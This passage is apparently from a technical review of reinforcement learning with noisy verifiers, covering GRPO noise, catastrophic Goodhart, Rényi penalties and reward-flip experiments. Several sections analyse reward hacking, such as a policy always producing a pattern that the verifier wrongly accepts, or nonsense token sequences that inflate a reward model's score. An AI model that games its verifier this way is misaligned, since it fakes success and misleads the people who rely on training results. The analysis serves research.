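For a fixed amount of random error, this floor rises as the reward variance falls. The paper does not mention that this rise is limited. RV includes the variance of the random error, so the ratio of that variance to RV cannot exceed 1. Division keeps the noise at full size in groups with nothing to learn, but does not make it arbitrarily large. Without the division, the floor would be $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2/G$, which shrinks with the error variance.

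The paper also bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of the update before normalisation by $\sqrt{G\cdot\mathrm{RV}}/\sigma_\varepsilon$. This bound is loose in the most important case, when all the reward variance is random error. The true ratio is then zero, but the bound is $\sqrt{G}$. Random error contributes nothing to the average update, so the same proof works with RV replaced by $\mathrm{RV}-\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the variance of the error-free part of the reward. The resulting bound is zero in this case.

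Neither bound covers a verifier that always gives the same rollout the same verdict. Such a verifier has no random error in this sense, so its mistakes count as part of the signal in the algebra.

The experiments in *RAGEN-2* support the idea that models learn little from low-variance groups. In one test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the training program sorted prompts by reward variance and updated a 3-billion-parameter model on only one quarter of them at each step.

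| Prompts used for updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 10.7% |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% |

This does not show that division makes such groups harmful, because the test did not compare runs with and without division. A second experiment gives more direct evidence. It kept the highest-variance prompts until they accounted for 90% of the total reward variance, and dropped the rest. Across four tasks, this filter raised average success by 3.7 points for GRPO but only 0.8 for Dr. GRPO, as one would expect if division amplifies noise. But the gain was 6.9 points for PPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation either. The paper's main explanation, which fits the PPO result better, is that when rewards barely differ, the task contributes little to the update, and the KL penalty and entropy bonus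 push the model towards generic reasoning.

High reward variance does not always indicate a useful training signal, either. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the filter's advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were random. Most of the variance then came from the ice rather than the model's choices.

### An update that rests on one success

With binary rewards, unequal rewards always differ by 1, so the variance of a mixed group is low only when nearly all its rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. The effect on the signal-to-noise ratio follows from Bay and Yearick's formula, in which √(k(G−k))/G multiplies the difference between the average gradients of the k successes and the G−k failures. Suppose the gradient of each rollout varies independently around the average for its class, with variance v. The difference between the two averages has variance

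$$v\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{G-k}\right)=\frac{vG}{k(G-k)}$$

Multiplying by the square of the factor in front gives v/G for every k. Under GRPO, every mixed group therefore adds the same amount of noise, while the signal is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G. A group of 16 with one success has about half the signal of an evenly split group, so it takes about four such groups to match the precision of one evenly split group.

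Dr. GRPO has the same signal-to-noise ratio within a group as GRPO, but when only one rollout succeeds, the signal is about a quarter and the noise about half of what they are in an evenly split group. Noisy groups therefore contribute less to the batch, but the model learns more slowly from hard prompts. Objectives that favour the upper tail of the rewards instead give rare successes more weight.

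The calculation assumes that successes are as varied as failures. If a problem has one natural solution and many ways to go wrong, a lone success is more informative than the formula implies.

At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts include a success. Groups of 64 would raise this to 47%, but they require four times as many rollouts, so the gain is no more than proportional. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* when they trained models to recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, which the models at first almost never did. They made successes more common by also training the model to imitate repairs that it wrote itself when shown both the correct and the corrupted step.

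### When most rewarded rollouts are wrong

Even a good verifier can reward more wrong rollouts than correct ones if correct ones are rare. Suppose the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a random 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the verifier rewards all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 34% of the rewarded rollouts are correct.

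Yet Youden's J is 0.98, close to that of a perfect verifier. In a very large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without errors that is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.01\times 0.99}}\approx 10.1$$

With errors, the verifier rewards 2.98% of rollouts, and the gap becomes

$$\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{0.0298\times 0.9702}}\approx 5.8$$

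So the signal falls by 43%, although two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. Real groups are too small to produce gaps this large, since the gap in a group of 16 cannot exceed 4.13. The averages still explain the direction of learning.

The learning signal remains because the false positives are spread across many wrong answers. If the wrong rollouts are divided evenly among 99 answers, each wrong answer appears 100 times and earns about two rewards, while the correct answer also appears 100 times and earns 100. Rejected rollouts lower an answer's average advantage, which is about −0.06 for each wrong answer and +5.7 for the correct one.

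Averaging reduces the noise from false positives relative to the signal only over many rollouts. On this prompt, 61% of the groups of 16 that produce any update contain no correct rollout. If the false positives push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, while the effect of correct rollouts grows in proportion to their number. The noise is therefore larger than the signal after one correct rollout and two false positives, but only about a seventh of it after 100 correct rollouts and 198 false positives.

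Errors that repeat on the same answer do not average out. Suppose the verifier rejects every wrong answer except one, which it always accepts, and that answer makes up 2% of wrong rollouts. The false positive rate, J and the share of correct rollouts among the rewarded ones are the same as before. But the accepted wrong answer now gets +5.7 every time, as the correct answer does, and is twice as common. In the mode equations of Rad and colleagues, the more common of two equally rewarded answers eventually takes all the probability, so training would end on the wrong answer. As the other wrong answers disappear, the measured false positive rate would rise towards 100% and J would fall towards zero.

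Lucky guesses present a similar base-rate problem without any verifier error. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues split the successes on a question with k options into those that come from reasoning, with probability $p_r$, and those that come from guessing when reasoning fails. The share that comes from reasoning is

$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)/k}$$

With four options and a $p_r$ of 10%, 31% of correct answers come from reasoning. This share alone does not show that training steers the model towards guessing, as they conclude, because three in four guesses fail and count against guessing. The direction of training depends on whether an attempt to reason succeeds more often than a guess. If reasoning succeeds 20% of the time and guessing 25%, training on outcomes will favour guessing even with a perfect verifier.

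### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty offers some protection against wrong rewards. It equals β times the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of a rollout's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the new model's rollouts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely when reward errors have a heavy tail. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned reward model predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model's score U is the true utility V plus an error X.

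For a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an average score as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rollouts scoring above t to c/t for some constant c, and leave their relative proportions alone. These rollouts score at least t, so together they add at least c to the average score. If $\bar F(t)$ is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

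$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so dividing it by t leaves a constant. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the penalty goes to zero. The table compares a power-law tail, $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, at c = 10. The average score rises by about 15 with the power-law tail and about 10 with the exponential one.

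| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, power-law tail (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can be only slightly more useful than that model, even as its score rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

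The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. In the last row of the table, the reference model would produce a score above a million once in $10^{18}$ rollouts, so no training run would sample one. The theorem also applies to a program that maximises the average score. GRPO does not quite do that, because its cap on advantages hides how extreme a score is.

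Light tails are safer, but only under the strong condition that error and utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that if both are also light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This policy weights each rollout's probability by exp(U/β), where the reward U is the sum of error X and utility V, and β is the strength of the penalty. The weight is therefore the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), and because X and V are independent, the second factor raises expected utility regardless of the error.

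The guarantee no longer holds if the error depends on utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre rollouts with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise average utility above 1.

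To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing dangerous. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of rollouts would add 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. These searches covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts. If reward models are light-tailed, as the samples suggest, the well-known eventual decline in quality under heavy optimisation against them must come from errors that depend on the content of the answer.

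### Penalising large probability ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the order-2 divergence averages the ratio and then takes the logarithm. A rare rollout whose probability has risen greatly therefore adds much more to the order-2 divergence than to the KL divergence. For the three power-law policies in the table above, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, so it rises with the threshold instead of approaching zero.

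Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the rollout's reward and λ depends on the limit. Under a Rényi limit of order α, the multiplier is proportional to $(r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ above some threshold t and zero below it. With λ = 1 and t = 0, a rollout with reward 50 gets a multiplier about $10^{21}$ times that of a rollout with reward 0.8 under KL, about 62 times under Rényi order 2, and 1.6 times under order 10.

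The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $\exp(-(x/K)^\theta)$ for some scale K. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. For a policy with Rényi divergence D from the reference, the gain in average reward is at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,[D+C_{\alpha,\theta}]^{1/\theta}+2\right)$$

where C measures the spread of the rewards under the reference model and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant. A similar bound applies to best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. There the score grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

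The bound rules out an unlimited score at a fixed divergence, but it is loose. At zero divergence the policy is the reference model and gains nothing, while the bound still allows a gain of more than 2C. The bound also limits only the score, so a policy can satisfy it and still gain its whole score from errors.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model using GRPO with four answers per prompt. A small reward model supplied the training score, and a stronger one, not used in training, served as a proxy for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off.

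A weakness of the comparison is that all runs used the same penalty coefficient. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. A KL run with a larger coefficient might have levelled off too.

The explanation is also uncertain. The paper attributes the collapse to extreme scores that dominate the update, but standardised advantages in a group of four cannot exceed √3, or 1.73. The power transform instead flattens the differences among the other answers. Scores of −1, 0.5, 1 and 2 normally give advantages of −1.50, −0.12, +0.35 and +1.27. Raising the scores to the eighth power first gives the top answer +1.73 and the other three between −0.59 and −0.57, so the update barely distinguishes among those three, as in the group with the reward of 50.

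A second set of runs added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores. Training stayed stable with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, but the paper lists no run with a KL penalty and this noise, so the result does not show that the Rényi penalties were the reason for the stability.

In a third experiment, the heavy tail arose because a model learned to produce token sequences, often nonsense, that a frozen reward model scored abnormally highly. With a KL penalty, the score from a separate reward model eventually fell as the target score rose, but with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 it plateaued. This test is closer to real reward hacking, although it has the same problem of unequal penalty strength. It also makes the earlier searches less reassuring, since the tail of the reward model's scores grew heavier once a policy had trained against it.

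### Binary rewards

Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards that have no upper limit, or at least a range so wide that a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. A model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards always have a maximum. Binary rewards are far from this regime. Raising the share of rewarded rollouts from 1% to 50% requires at least 1.6 nats of KL divergence. The theorem on light-tailed errors does not apply to binary rewards either, because it assumes unlimited utility, and the Rényi bound is not useful because the average reward cannot rise by more than 1. The bound on advantages, the signal-to-noise ratio of a lone success and the base-rate calculation all hold for binary rewards.

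A policy can exploit a verifier's false positives even when the reward is bounded. Suppose the model cannot solve a prompt, and one in 1,000 of the reference model's rollouts contains a pattern that the verifier always accepts. A policy that always produces the pattern receives the full reward of 1 at a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is 0.28, which leaves a net objective of 0.72. A correct solution that was equally rare at the start would incur the same penalty, so the KL term does not favor it over the exploit.

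## Experiments that flip rewards at random

Several research groups have tested the theory directly by reversing some of an accurate verifier's verdicts at random during training, then scoring the trained model with the original verifier. Their results range from almost no damage to a loss of 30 points. The experiments differ most in whether they reverse the rewards of all rollouts for a question together or one rollout at a time.

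### Flipping all the rewards for a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with 40% of the rewards flipped. Gupta and Joshi report that the flips applied to whole questions and that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. The noisy run kept 95% of the improvement with a Youden's J of 0.2. With half the questions flipped, J is zero, and the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was then 0.4 and, under the theory, learning should only have slowed.

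The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks because the model's starting accuracy was low. A model that goes from 5% to 75% in a short training run probably already had much of the ability but failed to use it or to present its answers properly. Lv and colleagues also trained the same model with rewards only for phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers, and its accuracy still peaked above 70%. A score of 72% after noisy training may therefore reflect little learning about which answers are correct.

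Plesner and colleagues provide the most replicated results. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the model's program passed. They used GRPO with groups of 16 rollouts, ordinary ratio clipping and no KL penalty. Each time a problem came up, the training code had a fixed probability of reversing every test result in that problem's group. Each score below is the average of two late evaluations, at steps 239 and 259, over three to six runs per setting.

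| Groups flipped | Validation score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The estimated loss in validation score stays within a point with up to 20% of rewards flipped and is about two points at 30%, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, all of which used the same 90 validation problems, each worth 1.1 points.

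Other training choices had larger effects than moderate noise. Setting top-p to 0.95 instead of 1, which slightly narrows the set of tokens sampled, lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by 7 points even when the rewards had no errors.

With 40% of rewards flipped, the best pass@1 fell from 0.814 to 0.756, but pass@16 stayed at 0.894. The model could still solve about as many problems when given 16 attempts, but it solved them less reliably. These figures come from only two runs per setting.

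When 50% of the test results are flipped at random, they carry no information. Late scores in these runs varied widely, with a mean of 0.355 and a standard deviation of 0.339, but the best scores averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The penalty for missing code blocks, which the flips don't affect, can explain this gain. The gain is about a quarter of that from clean training, so better formatting may account for a similar part of the improvement in the other runs.

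A smaller experiment used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio per rollout. Qwen3 8B started at 0.540 and reached 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.603 with 30%. With one run per setting and a gain of only six points, this test could easily miss a moderate drop in accuracy caused by the flipped rewards.

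### Flipping one rollout at a time

Plesner and colleagues also tried three other patterns, all with a flip probability of 10%.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, last | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
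| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

The two patterns of flips that differ between rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.0 to 4.9 points at the last one. These figures come from two runs per pattern for Qwen3 8B and one per pattern for GLM4 9B, which is too few to rank the two patterns. Both models did worse with either pattern than with flips shared by the group.

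The difference arises partly from groups in which every program passes all its tests. Flipping a whole group's rewards together keeps them equal, so these groups produce no update. Flipping each rollout's reward separately with 10% probability makes the rewards unequal in 81% of these groups, and flipping each test result separately does so in 99%. The resulting updates consist entirely of error, and they become more common as the model improves and more groups pass every test.

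Rad and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual rollouts at much higher rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two passes, or 1,410 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and measured pass@1 on 594 other problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Pass@1 | Change from the start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
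| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, the model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and got worse when J was negative. At a J of 0.3, false positives lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives did, a difference of about eight of the 594 problems. The theory also predicts that false positives do more harm than false negatives to a model that fails most problems at the start.

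The size of the collapse at a J of −0.1 is harder to explain. At the starting accuracy, the equation of Rad and colleagues gives a push about an eighth as strong as in the run with only false negatives, which gained 3.2 points. That suggests a loss of less than one point, but the model lost almost all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer as the model got worse and ran past the length limit. The software gives such answers a reward of zero, which could reduce J further. The parameters shared by all prompts may also matter, because a single habit, such as writing code that doesn't run, makes every answer wrong, while no single habit makes them all correct.

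El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest losses. They flipped the rewards of individual rollouts in groups of five. They trained for ten passes with one fixed random seed, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and no ratio clipping. The table gives their Dr. GRPO results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with and without the correction for known error rates.

| False positive rate, false negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
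|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The worst uncorrected run lost 30.7 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points at a J of 0.3, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. The results do not include accuracy before training, so Llama-3.2-3B may have resisted the noise or may have had little to gain from training.

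### Why the losses differ

One model gains 71 points from clean training and another gains 8, so the share of the gain that remains when rewards are flipped is a fairer measure than the number of points lost. For the MBPP runs, the table shows validation scores multiplied by 100.

| Model and task | What each flip covers | J | Before training | Clean | Noisy | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
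| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Question | 0.2 | 4.8 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Group | 0.4 | 48.7 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Group | 0.2 | 48.7 | 89.0 | 80.6 | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Rollout | 0.8 | 48.7 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Rollout | 0.7 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python, false negatives only | Rollout | 0.3 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 40% |
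| Qwen2.5-3B, Python, false positives only | Rollout | 0.3 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 23% |

Whether flips apply to single rollouts or whole groups explains part of the pattern. On MBPP, flipping the rewards of 10% of single rollouts reduced performance about as much as flipping the rewards of 30% of whole groups.

The training budget also matters. In the MBPP runs, the model trained on clean rewards reached its best score at step 209 on average, so slower runs had time to catch up by step 259. Each problem came up about 33 times, with new flips each time, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. Rad and colleagues used each problem only twice, and accuracy was still rising with both clean and noisy rewards when training ended, so we can't tell from their results whether noise caused a permanent loss or only a delay. Larger groups may not make up for the effect of noise, as *Quantifying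 Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Some models are also unstable without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.658 with clean rewards and then fell to 0.505 by the last checkpoint. With 10% of groups flipped, it reached 0.651 and ended at 0.542. The collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in the same model could therefore be partly due to instability that noise made worse, although they used a different task and algorithm.

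Gupta and Joshi point to the fixed budget, the KL penalty and the lack of ratio clipping as reasons for the large losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. The penalty seems the weakest explanation. With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01 and a J of 0.1, reaching the optimum of the penalised objective under Dr. GRPO would multiply the odds of success by exp(J/β), or about 22,000. A problem that the model solved 10% of the time before training would then be solved more than 99.9% of the time, so that optimum cannot account for losses of 26 or 31 points. Slow learning and highly variable updates are more likely causes.

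In 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B, El Mansouri and colleagues restored ratio clipping to uncorrected training. Ordinary clipping limits raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points at all three noise levels, while very tight limits lowered it by 1.0 to 7.4 points. The team did not repeat the test with clean rewards, so clipping may have improved training in general without reducing the damage from reward errors.

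### What the corrections gained

When the error rates were known exactly, the backward correction raised accuracy by 0.5 to 15.5 points across the GSM8K and MATH runs. With light noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the clean run by up to 5.3 points, which El Mansouri and colleagues say may be due to a regularising effect.

A simpler explanation is that the correction weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward, because under Dr. GRPO it only divides every advantage by J. If Llama-3.2-1B learns better with larger advantages relative to the penalty, the clean run would benefit from the same change. A clean run with rewards multiplied by 1/J would test this. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the correction helped by repairing the reward signal or by tuning the balance between reward and penalty.

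For a more realistic test, El Mansouri and colleagues replaced the answer key with learned reward models and estimated their error rates on a fifth of the training data. They used correct reference answers for half of this sample and altered the answers for the other half, for example by changing numbers. On GSM8K, the Dr. GRPO correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's scores by about 2.3 points with either reward model, and Llama-3.2-1B's by 4.5 points with one and 6.7 with the other. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.6% to 8.7%.

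In one version of their GRPO experiments, they standardised the corrected rewards as usual, which cancels the correction and leaves ordinary GRPO. Comparing this version with the ordinary GRPO runs therefore gives an accidental measure of run-to-run variation.

| Source of rewards, Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K | Uncorrected | Correction cancelled by standardisation | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with simulated flips | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
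| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that correcting the rewards alone is harmful. Their own algebra implies that this correction should change nothing, so the 3.7-point drop is more likely to be due to chance. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points, less than that drop. It came out ahead in all three comparisons, so the gain may be real, but one run per setting is not enough to establish its size.

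Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction. They estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small verifier model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it when the simulated checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction assumes random errors, yet the largest of these gains came with an error that depends on format. Later experiments found that the correction failed on another systematic error, wrong answer labels.

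### Whether noise ever helps

Some noisy runs scored higher than clean ones. GLM4 9B ended at 0.895 with 10% of groups flipped and 0.884 with clean training. Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.678 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.658 without flips. Qwen3 8B reached a best pass@1 of 0.841 with 10% flips and 0.814 without. This may be because noise helps training escape poor solutions or prevents overfitting.

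Differences between runs better explain most of these results. They can be measured using the grid of false positive and false negative rates in Plesner and colleagues. Swapping the two rates makes practically no difference in that design, so a run with rates of 0.05 and 0.15 is effectively a repeat of one with 0.15 and 0.05. The grid has ten such pairs, and the best scores within a pair differ by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 2.6. A single noisy run that beats the clean average by a point or two is therefore weak evidence that noise helps.

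For GLM4 9B, the last-checkpoint scores have standard deviations of 1.2 points with noise and 0.6 without, over three runs each. The noisy runs' 1.1-point lead at that checkpoint is well within the uncertainty, and the clean runs scored higher at the best checkpoint. The Llama result is based on one noisy run.

The pass@1 gain for Qwen3 8B, about two and a half of the 90 problems, is larger than the spread between its runs, but each average comes from only two runs. In a larger set of runs, scored on the average share of tests passed, noisy training was 0.6 points behind. Plesner and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not show that noise improves generalisation. They also present a toy optimisation problem in which random reward errors let some runs escape a poor region, but it has no separate test set and does not use whole-group flips.

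### Errors that depend on the answer

Experiments with random flips cannot show whether a model will learn to exploit a verifier, because the model has no way to trigger a flip. In most of these experiments, a new flip can also undo the effect of an earlier one when the same question is used again.

Real errors also fall between independent flips and whole-group flips. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of rule-based checkers in which failures within groups of eight had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A value of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the whole group shares one outcome. Part of that correlation may come from question difficulty.

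The two reward models used on GSM8K show that J can fail to predict which verifier trains a better model. AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 0.02 and a false negative rate of 0.39, for a J of 0.59. The other reward model had rates of 0.22 and 0.32, for a J of 0.46. Yet training with AceMath-7B-RM gave lower accuracy in all three of El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected comparisons, with gaps of 1.7, 4.1 and 11.5 points. The estimated J values have standard errors of about 0.02, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result. But the estimates are based on reference answers and altered copies of them, and the reward models may make different mistakes on answers written by the model being trained.

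Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With the smaller judge, Qwen3 8B's score peaked at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results that should have passed, but the smaller judge accepted more results that should have failed than the larger one did. Qwen3 8B ended training with the smaller judge below the 0.806 it reached with 40% of groups flipped.

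This comparison does not prove that false positives caused the decline. Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge, and they measured each judge on programs from the model it was training. A model that writes more faulty programs gives its judge more chances to accept one, so lower precision can result from poor training as well as cause it. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advising practitioners to prioritise precision, but Plesner and colleagues write in the latest version that their experiments do not support a general preference for precision over recall.

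## Experiments with wrong labels and verifier blind spots

In the experiments with random flips, a question that got a wrong reward on one pass usually got the right one on the next. But when the answer key is wrong, the verifier accepts the same wrong answer and rejects the correct one every time the question comes up, so the model has many chances to learn the mistake.

Youden's J shows what a wrong label does to a single question. The verifier rejects every correct rollout, so the false negative rate is 1. It accepts only those wrong rollouts that give the listed answer. If they make up a share m of all wrong rollouts, the false positive rate is m, and

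$$J = 1 - m - 1 = -m$$

On a mislabelled question, the verifier is therefore no better than chance, and it is worse than chance if the model ever produces the listed answer. A flipped question is worse, with a J of −1, because every wrong answer earns the reward. The average J is 0.2 when 40% of questions are flipped and between 0.2 and 0.6 when 40% are mislabelled. Wrong labels don't cancel out over repeated passes, even though they look milder than flips by this measure.

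A verifier blind spot tied to a property of the rollout can also recur across questions, so the model can gain reward from it even on new questions.

### A "100% wrong" dataset

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) starts with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for their work on spurious rewards. It pairs competition problems with wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had reported that training on these answers gave a MATH-500 score within 5 points of training on correct ones. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

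To clean the dataset, they had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem and compared the labels with these lists using a symbolic checker. GPT-5 then judged the labels that still appeared wrong. They inspected 100 examples by hand, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated the process with new samples until a sample of 100 contained no errors. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4% is the true rate, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time, so either the first sample was unlucky or the cleaning missed some correct labels. Any that remain would make the measured damage too small.

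Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes, or about 600 steps, with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. With only wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (both American mathematics competitions). It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The average loss rose with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is clear, but the smallest losses are uncertain because Zhu and Kang scored one answer per problem and each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

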